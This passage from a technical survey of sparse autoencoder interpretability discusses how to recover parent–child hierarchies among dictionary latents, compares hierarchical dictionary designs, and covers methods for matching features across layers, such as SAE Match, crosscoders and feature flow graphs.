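The score may also depend on how the probe is trained. In the two-feature construction from the discussion of absorption, with no absorption, the parent feature is active on 25% of inputs and the child feature on 5%. A probe computed as the average activation on the child's inputs minus the average elsewhere has a cosine of 0.62 with the parent's direction. A classifier that separates the two groups by the widest margin would use only the child feature, so its cosine with the parent would be 0. The true parent would therefore pass with the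 first probe and fail with the second. Real activations are less tidy, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

Comparing the parent's and child's decoder directions cannot replace the probe. Among pairs with perfect coverage, the average absolute cosine between those directions was 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK dictionary. Some of these pairs were presumably spurious, but the low averages suggest that a decoder cosine cutoff would miss most parents.

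### Requirements for a whole hierarchy

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) set out a broader list of requirements, drawing on older research about taxonomies. Each latent should first be interpretable by itself. The table gives their other six requirements and how they score each one on image dictionaries.

| Requirement | Score |
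|---|---|
| Hierarchical abstractness | Share of pairs in which the child is more specific than the parent |
| Sibling similarity | Average similarity between the images that most activate a parent's children |
| Activation implication | Coverage |
| Activation dominance | Share of inputs activating both latents on which the parent fires at least as strongly |
| Frequent refinement | Share of the parent's inputs on which at least one child fires |
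| Conditional correlation | Rank correlation between the parent's activation and its strongest child's, over inputs where any child fires |

They treat a latent as more specific if the images it fires on resemble each other more. They checked this measure on the human-made class hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and found the child class more specific than its parent in 94% of pairs.

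Frequent refinement is the least strict requirement. A tennis latent should often fire together with a child latent for rackets or serves, but a picture of tennis can match none of the children. Dominance also holds only on average, since a model can assign a higher probability to a picture showing an egg than to the egg having come from a chicken.

Conditional correlation is a test for what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, where both latents fire but the parent fires more weakly when the child fires more strongly. This can happen in the absorption construction, where the parent latent fires at $a - \delta b$ if the parent feature has strength $a$ and the child feature has strength $b$. With $a = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the parent latent fires at 0.8 when the child feature has strength 0.4 and at 0.2 when it has strength 1.6. Coverage is perfect in both cases, so it doesn't detect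 the weakening.

### Building a graph

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, recovered a hierarchy from a trained dictionary with 8,192 latents for the image model CLIP. For each pair, they computed a weighted form of coverage,

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{active}} f_j}{\sum_{j\ \text{active}} f_j}$$

and made $i$ a parent of $j$ if $C_{ij}$ exceeded a threshold. The weights make the child's strong activations count for more. Suppose a child fires at 10, 8, 1 and 1 on four inputs, and the parent is active only on the first two. Plain coverage is 0.5, while the weighted version is 18/20, or 0.9. But the parent's strength does not enter the formula, so the political child of the time latent would still pass.

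Grandien and colleagues used the same formula and then cleaned up the graph:

1. They dropped latents that fired on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images.
2. They drew an edge from parent to child wherever $C_{ij}$ was at least 0.9.
3. They removed top-level latents with fewer than five descendants, along with any descendants that no other top-level latent shared.
4. They removed any latent whose children made up 5% or more of the dictionary.
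5. They deleted shortcuts, so that a latent is linked to its parent but not also directly to its grandparent.

The fourth step would probably remove a latent like the dense one in GPT-2, with no extra work. The fifth helps with naming, because a label should usually mention the closest broader latent. Adjusting the threshold changed the size of the graphs much more than it changed the comparison between dictionaries.

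Edges in such a graph still need checking. In a study by Wittenmayer and colleagues, human raters judged most pairs of linked latents to be mostly or fully related. The study also used a language model to pick the more general latent in each pair. Even among consistent and related latents, its choice agreed with the graph for only 79.79% of pairs. Near-duplicates cover each other almost completely, so it seems sensible to compare $C_{ij}$ with $C_{ji}$ before deciding on a direction.

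An edge can also stand for different relationships. Wittenmayer and colleagues count both a leatherback turtle (a kind of turtle) and a turtle's shell (a part of one) as children of "turtle", so a label writer would have to distinguish the two relationships.

### Allowing several parents

A latent for French statutes should have both a French parent and a legal one. Graphs built from conditional probabilities allow multiple parents, but many tools discard all but one. Bussmann and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring parent of each latent in their viewer to make the display readable. A label based on such a tree would identify French statutes only as a kind of French text or only as a kind of legal text.

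Adding every edge that passes a threshold causes the opposite problem, because some of the parents will be redundant or accidental. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, therefore compare whole sets of parents. All members of a set $P$ must fire together on enough of the child's tokens. If French and legal each have a coverage of 0.95, for example, they fire together on at least 90% of them. The set must also match what the child adds to the reconstruction:

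$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_j d_j - \sum_{i\in P} f_i d_i\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_j d_j\rVert^2}$$

The averages cover the tokens where the child fires. Suppose the statutes latent adds perpendicular components for French, law and something specific to statutes, each of length 1, and each parent adds its own component at the same strength. The legal parent alone scores 0.33 and the two parents together score 0.67, so the pair is the better match.

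Finally, the child must reduce the reconstruction error below what its parents achieve. If the statutes latent had no component of its own, its parents would already reconstruct everything it represents, and Shen and colleagues would reject it as redundant. This rule therefore gives a pure composite no parents, even though naming both parts would describe it well.

The matching formula has another weakness. If the child's direction contains only what is specific to statutes, and only the parents carry the French and legal components, the two-parent set scores −2. A dictionary without absorption would ideally have this arrangement, and the small parent–child cosines that Cao and colleagues measured suggest it may be common. The formula seems better suited to dictionaries in which children still share part of their parents' directions.

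Shen and colleagues also use the graph during training, moving shared content from children back to their parents and then rebuilding the graph. Their method recovered every parent set in artificial data with a known structure. On language model activations, they report that it finds more reliable relations than tree-structured dictionaries or graphs built after training.

### Dictionaries trained to contain a hierarchy

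The Matryoshka dictionary is the best-tested design. Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and require each of several prefixes of the list to reconstruct the activation without the latents that come later:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. Their main dictionaries, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, had 65,536 latents and prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. An early latent for female names must still fire on "Lily" even if a later latent represents that name, because the small prefixes would otherwise reconstruct "Lily" badly.

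In the two-feature construction, nested training replaces hard absorption with a little soft absorption. Suppose the smallest prefix contains only the parent latent. When both features are present, absorption adds $\delta^2$ to that prefix's squared error and lowers a sparsity penalty with weight $\lambda$ by $\lambda\delta$. The total change, $\delta^2 - \lambda\delta$, is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$, whereas without the prefix it is lowest at $\delta = 1$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the parent latent loses a tenth of its strength instead of all of it.

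With 40 active latents per token, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for a dictionary with the same activation rule but no nesting. It needed one latent per letter instead of three. Nesting lowered the explained variance from 72% to 70% and made training take about 50% longer.

Nesting orders latents from general to specific but doesn't record which latents are parents of which, so one still has to recover the links. Nesting doesn't make latents reproducible either. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, retrained a Matryoshka dictionary seven times, each time keeping the encoder directions of the latents that mattered most to the model's predictions. Only 197 latents were selected in both of the last two rounds.

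Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE arranges latents in levels, assigns each one a parent in an earlier level or no parent, and sets a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive. As in a Matryoshka dictionary, the early levels must reconstruct the model's activation by themselves, which pushes the parent's direction toward the child's concept. A fixed assignment would leave some children under parents that rarely fire, so Cao and colleagues periodically move inactive latents to parents with a large reconstruction error.

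Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka dictionaries on absorption and splitting, and reconstructed activations better. They also had the largest share of parent–child pairs that met both of the team's conditions, which is partly expected because they were designed around those conditions. Some assigned pairs still failed the reconstruction condition, and the team says rigid gating leaves more dead latents than other designs have.

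H-SAE has a stricter layout, in which each top-level latent has its own small dictionary of children that can contribute only when that latent is active. *Digging Deeper* (2026) describes a close variant in which every small dictionary has an encoder that takes the original input, and a TopK step selects the active children.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* by Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) describes an encoder that selects latents by matching pursuit. The encoder picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. Each remainder is perpendicular to the direction just removed. The method suits hierarchies in which a child's direction is perpendicular to its parent's, while siblings may point in similar directions.

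Costa and colleagues compared dictionaries on an artificial tree of 20 concepts. Standard dictionaries absorbed parents into children. A Matryoshka dictionary avoided this but made siblings' directions too dissimilar. Matching pursuit recovered both parent-child and sibling relationships unless the siblings were very similar.

The advantage did not carry over to GPT-2. There, Cao and colleagues found that matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction but did worse than plain TopK on absorption and splitting, and its latents were harder to interpret.

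### How these designs do on images

Grandien and colleagues trained six kinds of dictionary, each with about 6,144 latents, on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4 E2B. They used H-SAE's own hierarchy and built graphs for the others. The table gives average results on CLIP for five of the six. Two of these are Matryoshka dictionaries, one with nested widths, as above, and one trained to reconstruct the input with several different numbers of active latents.

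| Dictionary | Latents in the graph | Parents | Latents at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested widths | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. Even the plain TopK dictionary had sensible groups, with children that were usually more specific than their parents and similar to each other. But parents often fired when none of their children did, and when a parent and child both fired, their activation strengths were only weakly related.

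Nested sparsity gave the only deep graph. One branch runs from birds to chickens and on to roosters, hens and eggs. But some of the depth probably comes from near-duplicates. About 1,700 latents had an overlap above 0.5 with their closest sibling, meaning the two fired together on more than half of the images that activated either one.

In H-SAE, parents were more specific than their children in almost every pair, whereas a hierarchy requires the opposite. One parent represented kitchens and living rooms, but the images that most activated one of its children had no visible theme. Any latent with such mixed images gets a low specificity score, so the result seems to be due more to incoherent children than to children with broader meanings. The team's H-SAE also activated exactly one of 16 children for each active parent, so a child may activate even when none of them fits.

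Matching pursuit produced an empty graph because similar latents rarely fired together once the encoder had subtracted the first one. In a graph built with masked cosine instead, the child was more specific than the parent in only 3% of pairs, and average coverage was 0.12. The parent still fired at least as strongly as the child in 94% of cases where both were active, so a good score on one requirement doesn't establish a hierarchy.

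Soft absorption occurred in every design. The average correlation between parent and child strength was positive, but each dictionary had many groups where it was negative. Nested training reduced hard absorption but did not solve soft absorption, much as the $\lambda/2$ calculation suggests.

### What may not apply to text

The dictionaries for CLIP and DINOv2 used one vector per image, so two latents could fire together because two things appeared in the same picture. Wittenmayer and colleagues used small image patches partly to avoid making "field" a parent of "cow". Text dictionaries usually work on single tokens, which are closer to patches than to whole images. The Gemma 4 dictionaries also used patches, read from a layer of the language model, and showed similar trends. This gives some reason to expect the same difficulties with text.

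The scores would need more care. A latent for the word "the" is very specific, but it fires on texts that have little in common, so it would count as abstract under a measure based on how similar those texts are. Dominance could also mislead, since an absorbing child such as the "short" latent can fire much more strongly than its parent.

For text there is some evidence from known categories. In *HiPACE*, Zhang used word families from WordNet, a database that links words to broader and narrower ones, to study dictionaries for Pythia-160M. Zhang first derived when a single family latent is cheaper than separate latents for its $k$ active members. If using one latent costs $\lambda$ and leaving out each member's own part adds $\alpha^2$ to the squared error, the family latent costs $\lambda + k\alpha^2$ and the separate ones cost $k\lambda$. The family latent is therefore cheaper when

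$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

The gap between parent and child decoder directions followed the predicted ordering on families held out from the analysis, with partial correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. Randomly assembled families did not show the effect. These results are good evidence that decoder directions reflect real word families, but they do not show whether an automatic method would find the right parent for a given latent.

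### Building a hierarchy in or recovering it

An SAE with a built-in hierarchy meets some of these requirements automatically, so meeting them is no longer evidence that one latent is the parent of another. In a Tree SAE or H-SAE, an assigned parent fires whenever its child does, whatever the two latents mean. Both designs also give each child only one parent, so a latent for French statutes can't be placed under both French and law. H-SAE also gives every parent the same number of children, such as 16, though there is no reason to expect every concept to divide into that many.

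Recovering the links after training allows a latent to have any number of parents and children, or no parent if none fits. But faults in the dictionary carry over to the links. For example, a graph built from coverage will omit fully absorbed parents, whose labels most need correcting. Decoder directions or probes may find some of these parents.

Recording parents during training has so far shown only a small advantage. When Cao and colleagues searched their Tree SAEs for valid pairs, the parents assigned during training did only slightly better than masked cosine on the same dictionaries. Most of the benefit seems to come from better latents, which a Matryoshka dictionary also provides. Grandien and colleagues suggest fixing the top of the hierarchy during training and finding the lower levels afterwards, but they have not tested this.

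Anyone working with published dictionaries has to recover the parent links themselves, and two dictionaries of different widths share no training that could establish them. Coverage and probes still work across widths if both dictionaries take activations from the same layer and are run on the same tokens. Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries use Matryoshka training, so one could also search for parents first among the latents of the inner prefixes, which tend to be more general.

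## The same feature in the next layer

Dictionaries of different widths at the same layer reconstruct the same vectors, but dictionaries at adjacent layers reconstruct different ones because the model changes the vector in between. When a latent has no match in the next layer, the model may have dropped or altered the feature, or the two dictionaries may have divided up similar activations differently.

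### Why directions tend to persist

Each layer adds to the residual stream and does not overwrite it. If $x_\ell$ is the vector for one token after layer $\ell$, then

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + a_{\ell+1} + m_{\ell+1}$$

where $a$ and $m$ are the outputs of the next layer's attention sublayer and MLP. Suppose $x_\ell$ contains the direction for "panic" at strength 4. Then $x_{\ell+1}$ contains it at strength 4 too, unless the next layer adds or subtracts something along that direction. A dictionary trained on $x_{\ell+1}$ therefore has reason to include a latent with the same decoder direction.

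In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) measured how similar a token's vectors are in adjacent layers, after subtracting each layer's average vector. The vectors were fairly similar, and more similar in larger models.

The directions of individual features can still drift. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained a single dictionary on all layers of an 18-layer model, giving each latent a separate decoder direction at each layer. Most latents' directions were much more stable than chance, but they drifted substantially, even across layers where the latent remained strong. In a related experiment on the vectors before and after one MLP, latents present in both often had quite different directions in each. The MLP seems to pass on many features with the same meaning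 but in a different direction.

The biggest change comes at the start of the model. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for latents whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 with the decoder vector of some latent in the next layer.

| Model | Layers | Latents with a counterpart in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
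| GPT-2 small | 0 to 1 | 13% |
| GPT-2 small | 1 to 2 | 84% |
| GPT-2 small | later | 60–70% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 to 1 | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 to 2 | 48% |
| Gemma 2 2B | later | over 95% |

Their explanation is that layer 0 mostly encodes which token is present, before attention brings in context. This fits GPT-2 well but Gemma less well, because GPT-2's layer 0 dictionary uses the vector from before the first layer has run, while Gemma Scope's uses the vector from after it.

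A cosine of 0.3 is a loose standard, so many of these counterparts are probably not the same feature. The closest matches, though, seem to share a meaning. For the most persistent pairs in GPT-2, the average similarity between the two latents' labels was 0.68, compared with 0.16 for the least persistent. But most of the persistent pairs were for single names such as "Cruz" and "Matt", which are easy to label consistently.

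Residual stream vectors also get longer with depth, so a latent with a decoder direction of length 1 has to fire more strongly in a later layer to make up the same share of the vector. A constant difference in scale does not affect correlation or cosine similarity, but it does affect the distance between unscaled weights.

Researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each layer, which adds noise to the matching. As with dictionaries of different widths, some latents would fail to match even if the activations were the same at both layers.

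### Matching by activations

Balcells and colleagues compared latents by when they fire. They used public GPT-2 small dictionaries, which have 24,576 latents at each of 12 layers, about 295,000 in total. Comparing every latent with every latent in the next layer gives about 6.6 billion pairs. For each pair they computed the four activation measures described earlier over 10 million tokens, keeping running totals because there were too many activations to store.

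They tried decoder cosine early on but dropped it after unpromising results. One reason they give is that a feature's direction might change between layers while its meaning stays the same. Dictionaries trained on the same layer don't have this problem, so decoder cosine can be reasonable for comparing widths and less so for comparing layers.

They sorted latents into three groups using Pearson correlation. A latent is a pass-through if at least one latent in the next layer has a correlation of 0.95 or more with it. It disappears if no latent in the next layer does, and a latent appears if none in the previous layer does. They chose the cutoff with a binary search:

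1. They started at 0.5 and collected pairs with correlations near that value.
2. An experimenter looked at random pairs, with the labels that GPT-3.5 had written for each latent, and judged whether the meanings were equivalent.
3. They raised or lowered the cutoff accordingly and repeated the process until the range was narrow.

More than half the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and about 80% did in the later layers. Balcells and colleagues suggest that the model may build up features in early layers, use them later, and then drop them from the residual stream.

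The counts depend heavily on the cutoff, which seems too strict for this conclusion. The experimenter relied on labels that were sometimes wrong; the team found highly correlated latents with unrelated labels. Such errors make equivalent latents look different and push the cutoff up. A small change in scope can also put a latent below the cutoff. If a latent splits cleanly and its main successor keeps 90% of its energy, the similarity between them is $\sqrt{0.9}$, or 0.949, so the original latent is counted as having disappeared.

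Retraining alone could produce many of the same failures. In Lim and colleagues' Pythia-70M dictionaries, even latents that reappeared with every seed had a median correlation of only 0.90 with their counterparts, so a cutoff of 0.95 would have rejected at least half of them. Those were TopK dictionaries, which tend to be less stable than ReLU ones like GPT-2's, so the figure isn't a direct baseline. But without a retrained dictionary for the same layer of GPT-2, it is hard to tell how many of the disappearances come from the model rather than from retraining.

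### Whether vanished latents are hidden in the error

A latent could also seem to disappear because the next layer's dictionary fails to represent a feature that the model still has. In that case, the feature should be in the reconstruction error, $\varepsilon = x_{\ell+1} - \hat{x}_{\ell+1}$. Balcells and colleagues checked this by projecting the error onto the latent's decoder direction, $\varepsilon \cdot d_i$, on tokens where the latent had fired one layer earlier. If the error contained the feature, the projection should grow with the latent's activation. They saw no evidence of this and concluded that the features probably no longer exist in the next layer, perhaps because they have split or merged.

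This is good evidence against the simplest version of the concern, in which the feature keeps its direction and the next dictionary leaves it out. It is weaker evidence if the direction drifts, because the projection then captures only part of the feature. For example, if the new direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the old one, the projection shows only 30% of the feature's strength, even when the next dictionary misses it entirely.

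The test also used a different set of latents from the counts above, those whose coverage of every latent in the next layer was below 0.4. An ordinary split would leave a child with coverage close to 1, so this selection excluded most latents that had split. Merging seems more likely for the tested latents, since a merged latent also fires on many tokens that the old latent never covered.

### AND, OR and narrowing

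Some latents that appear at a layer seem to combine latents from earlier layers. Balcells and colleagues looked for latents with exactly two neighbors in the previous layer at a coverage of at least 0.999, and called these relationships approximate AND relations. They looked for approximate OR relations in the same way, using the converse of coverage.

| Relation | Latents in the earlier layer | Latent in the next layer |
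|---|---|---|
| AND | Places in the Baltic region; names and places, especially Estonian | Estonia |
| AND | Sheep; the word "Lamb" | Lamb |
| OR | Organizations with "Life" in their name; terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life" | The word "Life" |
| OR | Current status; current events | The word "currently" |

If each of two earlier latents fires on 99% of the later latent's tokens, the two fire together on at least 98% of those tokens. This lower bound falls as the number of earlier latents grows, which is one reason to look for pairs.

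These conditions establish only half of a logical relation. An AND gate should fire whenever both inputs do, but coverage measures only whether the inputs fire whenever the output does. Suppose the lamb latent fires on 300 tokens and both earlier latents fire on all of them, but the two also fire together on 2,700 others. Coverage is perfect, yet the lamb latent fires on only a tenth of the tokens where both inputs are active. It would then be a narrower latent with two parents, and a label that only joined the parents' labels would be too broad. The conditions for OR relations are incomplete in the same way, because the later latent may also fire on many tokens where neither earlier latent does. In either case, counting these tokens would show whether the full relation holds.

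Latents can also become narrower with depth. In one group of linked latents, a latent at layer 2 fires on "evidence" in court cases, economics and scientific data, while one at layer 4 fires mainly on evidence in court. In another group, a layer 5 latent fires on "special" in several contexts, and a layer 7 latent fires on "Special" in the titles of law enforcement officials.

In their dictionary for the vectors around an MLP, however, Lindsey and colleagues often found that a newly computed latent was more abstract than its strongest inputs. One such latent fires on words for uniqueness, while each of those inputs fires on a particular word, such as "special" or "exceptional". A label writer therefore can't assume that the later latent in a matched pair is the narrower one.

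It is also unclear whether the narrowing comes from the model or the dictionary. The layer 4 dictionary might have a court-evidence latent because a narrow latent can lower the sparsity penalty, as it can in a wider dictionary. If a retrained layer 2 dictionary also had one, the apparent change between layers would be weaker evidence that the model itself narrows the feature.

To test whether the links are causal, Balcells and colleagues switched off one latent at a time and measured the change in its neighbors at the next layer. They added back the first dictionary's reconstruction error so that only that latent's contribution was missing. Pairs with higher similarity scores showed larger effects on average, though this relationship was weakest for Jaccard overlap. A high score did not guarantee an effect. Sometimes another latent in the earlier layer may have been enough to activate the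 later one, which would hide the role of the one switched off.

### Matching by weights

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced SAE Match, which compares dictionaries without running any text through them. They assume that adjacent dictionaries contain much the same latents in a different order, so the task is to find the reordering, or permutation, that lines them up. Using decoder directions alone, they look for the permutation $\pi$ that minimizes

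$$\sum_i \lVert d_i^{A} - d_{\pi(i)}^{B}\rVert^2$$

for layers $A$ and $B$. This is one-to-one assignment, as in the comparison of widths. Their main version adds the corresponding distances for the encoder weights. In a test on layers 19 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the decoder alone did about as well as both together, and the encoder alone did poorly.

Gemma Scope's decoder directions all have length 1, so information about scale has to come from the JumpReLU thresholds $\theta_i$, which grow with depth along with the residual stream. Balagansky and colleagues therefore fold the thresholds into the weights. They divide each latent's encoder direction and bias by $\theta_i$, multiply its decoder direction $d_i$ by $\theta_i$, and set the new threshold to 1. The latent's activation changes from $f_i$ to $f_i/\theta_i$, so its contribution is still $f_i d_i$ and the dictionary's output is unchanged.

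Folding does change which latents match. The squared distance between two folded decoder directions is

$$\theta_i^2 + \theta_j^2 - 2\,\theta_i\theta_j \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Every permutation uses each latent once, so the squared terms have the same total, and the best permutation has the largest sum of $\theta_i\theta_j\cos(d_i,d_j)$. Suppose each layer has one latent with a threshold of 2 and one with a threshold of 5. Latents with equal thresholds have a cosine of 0.8, and latents with unequal thresholds have a cosine of 0.9. The unequal pairs have the larger sum without folding (1.8 versus 1.6), but the equal pairs have the larger sum with folding (23.2 versus 18).

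This calculation suggests the usual explanation for folding is incomplete. If every threshold in a layer grew by the same factor, every term in the sum would grow by that factor, and the decoder match would stay the same. So any improvement must come from differences between thresholds within a layer, or from a change in the balance between encoder and decoder. When thresholds are above 1, folding shrinks the encoder distances and enlarges the decoder distances, which gives more weight to the decoder, which matches better.

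### How well the permutations worked

Balagansky and colleagues used several tests of match quality on Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 16,000 latents:

- the squared distance between matched weights
- a language model's rating of whether two matched latents' labels had the same meaning, possibly the same meaning or different meanings
- how often matched latents fired together
- how well the matched latents could stand in for a layer of the model

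Folding improved the label ratings and made matched latents fire together more often. It also gave smaller distances, but this is weaker evidence. The team measured the distances on folded weights, and folded matching minimizes those same distances, so the result was close to guaranteed.

The language model rated almost no pairs in the early layers as having the same meaning, and the share began to rise only after layer 10. That seems too late for the initial change from tokens to context to explain it, since Cho and colleagues found that decoder directions in Gemma persist well after the first two transitions. Poor labels may be part of the reason, because the language model was given only the labels, and early latents may be harder to describe. Matched latents in the early layers still sometimes fired together.

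Differences in sparsity are probably another part of the explanation. The default dictionaries for layers 2, 3 and 4 have about 141, 59 and 125 active latents per token, while those for layers 5 to 24 have between 68 and 83. When Balagansky and colleagues chose early dictionaries with more similar numbers of active latents, the matched latents reconstructed the next layer's activations much better. Choosing dictionaries this way is an easy precaution for anyone comparing Gemma Scope layers.

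The overall level of sparsity matters too. They tried five levels on layers 20 and 21 and found that matched latents explained the most variance at about 70 active latents per token. With fewer, the dictionaries probably miss too much of the activation. With more than 100, many more latents have to be matched correctly on each token, and mistakes add noise.

To test whether matched latents can replace a layer, the team encoded the activation with one dictionary, reordered the latents, and decoded with the next layer's dictionary. From about layer 10 onward, this skipped a layer with little loss in the model's predictions. But decoding with the original dictionary, without any matching, did as well in those layers and better in earlier ones. The result shows that matched latents add similar vectors, which latents paired by a bad permutation would not do. It provides little evidence about whether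 matching captures what the skipped layer changed.

### What a permutation cannot express

A permutation gives every latent exactly one partner. Suppose layer $A$ has latents for evidence, sheep and the word "Lamb", and layer $B$ has latents for court evidence, scientific evidence and lamb. The correct links are a split and an approximate AND:

| Layer $A$ | Correct links | One-to-one match |
|---|---|---|
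| Evidence | Court evidence; scientific evidence | Court evidence |
| The word "Lamb" | Lamb | Lamb |
| Sheep | Lamb | Scientific evidence |

The permutation drops one link from the split and one from the merge, then pairs the two leftover latents, which have nothing in common. It would also assign unrelated partners to latents that have truly appeared or disappeared. If half the latents in a GPT-2 dictionary had no counterpart in the next layer, a permutation would still assign partners to all 12,288 of them.

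Setting a maximum distance between matched features can remove many of these false pairs. When Balagansky and colleagues kept only the closest matches and decoded the remaining latents with the original dictionary, the closest matches gave the best reconstructions. This limit does not recover the missing links, though, and the team acknowledges that some features do not match one to one.

*Semantic Convergence* (2025) compares latents between models and also uses many-to-one matching, the nearest-neighbor rule from the comparison of widths. This rule would recover the merge but only one link of the split if it started from the earlier layer, and the reverse if it started from the later layer. The transport plans of Suvorikova and colleagues can represent the merge and the split at once.

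*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) argues that matching by weights works for consecutive layers, where the two dictionaries' activation spaces are similar, but becomes less accurate when layers are further apart. The paper instead compares the activations on which each latent fires, after placing them in a shared space. Another option might be to learn a map from one layer's vectors to the next's before comparing directions. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used such maps in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* to move dictionaries between models of different sizes.

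### Sharing one dictionary across layers

Several designs avoid matching by training one set of latents on many layers. The best known is the crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues. It gives each latent a single activation for each token, but separate encoder and decoder weights for every layer:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell} f + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

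Under this definition, a feature is the same in two layers if it is active on the same tokens, even if its direction has changed. The length of the latent's decoder vector at each layer indicates how strongly the latent contributes at that layer.

Sharing latents removes a lot of duplication. In one example from the paper, two features persist through five layers and combine to form a third, present in the last three layers. Separate dictionaries would need 13 latents for these features, while an ideal crosscoder would need three. On the 18-layer model, a crosscoder had a lower loss than separate dictionaries with the same total number of latents, but it needed about twice the training compute to reach the same loss.

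The lengths of a latent's decoder vectors may exaggerate how many layers it uses. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models. They removed one layer's input at a time and measured how much each latent's activation changed. A latent's score was the sum of these changes divided by the largest one. If removing one layer changes a latent's activation by 80%, removing another changes it by 40%, and removing any of the others has no effect, the score is 1.2/0.8, or 1.5. A latent that depended equally on all eight layers would score 8. The average score was about 2, while the same calculation on decoder lengths gave more than 7.

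Treating this as a failure to find features that span layers, as they do, seems too strong. If a feature persists through eight layers, a crosscoder can detect it in one and still reconstruct it correctly in all eight. Lindsey and colleagues tried a version that restricts each latent's encoder to one layer, and found it promising for tracing how features interact.

The other results give better reasons for concern. On three of the four models, the standard crosscoder's latents were 13 to 18 points worse than those of separate dictionaries at identifying categories such as topics and occupations. Demou and colleagues improved on both the standard crosscoder and the separate dictionaries by making the weights for different layers share a common structure. They also randomly hid layers during training, which roughly doubled the dependence score. But the latents identified categories best when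 no layers were hidden and the score stayed near 2, so wider dependence on layers does not seem to explain the improvement.

Lawson and colleagues instead trained one ordinary dictionary on the vectors from every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. Each latent has the same direction at every layer but can be active at some layers and inactive at others. They expected a latent to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones, but on any one token a latent was usually active at only one layer. Over many tokens, most latents were active at several layers. Variation within single tokens made up only about 1–10% of the variance in the layers at which a given latent was active.

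This could happen because a feature's direction changes between layers, so that it needs a new latent. To test this, Lawson and colleagues applied learned transformations that bring each layer's vectors closer to the form they take in the last layer. Activity on single tokens then spread over somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern remained. Competition between latents could be another cause, because the dictionary keeps only the 32 strongest at each layer. A latent with constant strength can therefore drop out as others grow stronger.

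*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes RouteSAE, which also uses one shared dictionary but has a small router pick a single layer for each token. On Llama 3.2 1B, RouteSAE had 22.5% more interpretable latents than a baseline dictionary on one layer. Picking layers at random also produced better label ratings than using a single layer, so part of the gain comes from training on more layers. Because RouteSAE uses only one layer per token, it cannot show whether a feature is still present in the next layer.

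| Design | What a latent has in common across layers | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Separate dictionaries | Nothing, so researchers must match latents afterwards | A built-in link between layers |
| Crosscoder | Its activation on each token | Separate activations at each layer |
| Multi-layer SAE | Its direction | Features whose direction drifts |
| RouteSAE | Its direction | Activity at layers the router did not choose |

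None of these designs links the existing latents in Gemma Scope or their labels, so anyone using those dictionaries still has to match them. Sharing latents across layers also does not record how a feature changes. If a feature for "evidence" narrows to court evidence between layers 2 and 4, a crosscoder would need a separate latent for each version, because a single latent has only one activation per token. The crosscoder does not mark the second latent as a narrower version of the first, so finding that relation takes the same parent-child tests as in a single-layer dictionary.

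## Tracing a feature through many layers: flow graphs and their causal tests

Comparing adjacent layers shows whether a latent has a counterpart in the previous layer. A flow graph joins many such comparisons to trace a latent through the whole model. It also includes each layer's attention and MLP outputs, so it can suggest where a feature entered the residual stream. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for Gemma 2 2B, mostly from the decoder directions of Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 latents. The links are based only on similarity, so finding out whether an earlier latent helps cause a later one requires a separate test.

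### Three possible sources for a latent

Take a latent in the residual stream after some layer, with decoder direction $d$. Laptev and colleagues compare it with every latent in three other dictionaries: the residual stream after the previous layer ($R$), the current layer's attention output ($A$) and its MLP output ($M$). The score for each dictionary $P$ is the highest decoder cosine with any of its latents:

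$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \; d \cdot d_k^{(P)}$$

All directions have length 1. The pattern of scores suggests where the latent came from.

| $s^{(R)}$ | $s^{(M)}$ or $s^{(A)}$ | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Both low | Carried over from the previous layer |
| High | At least one high | Already present, then processed by the MLP or attention |
| Low | At least one high | Newly created by the MLP or attention |
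| Low | Both low | Unexplained |

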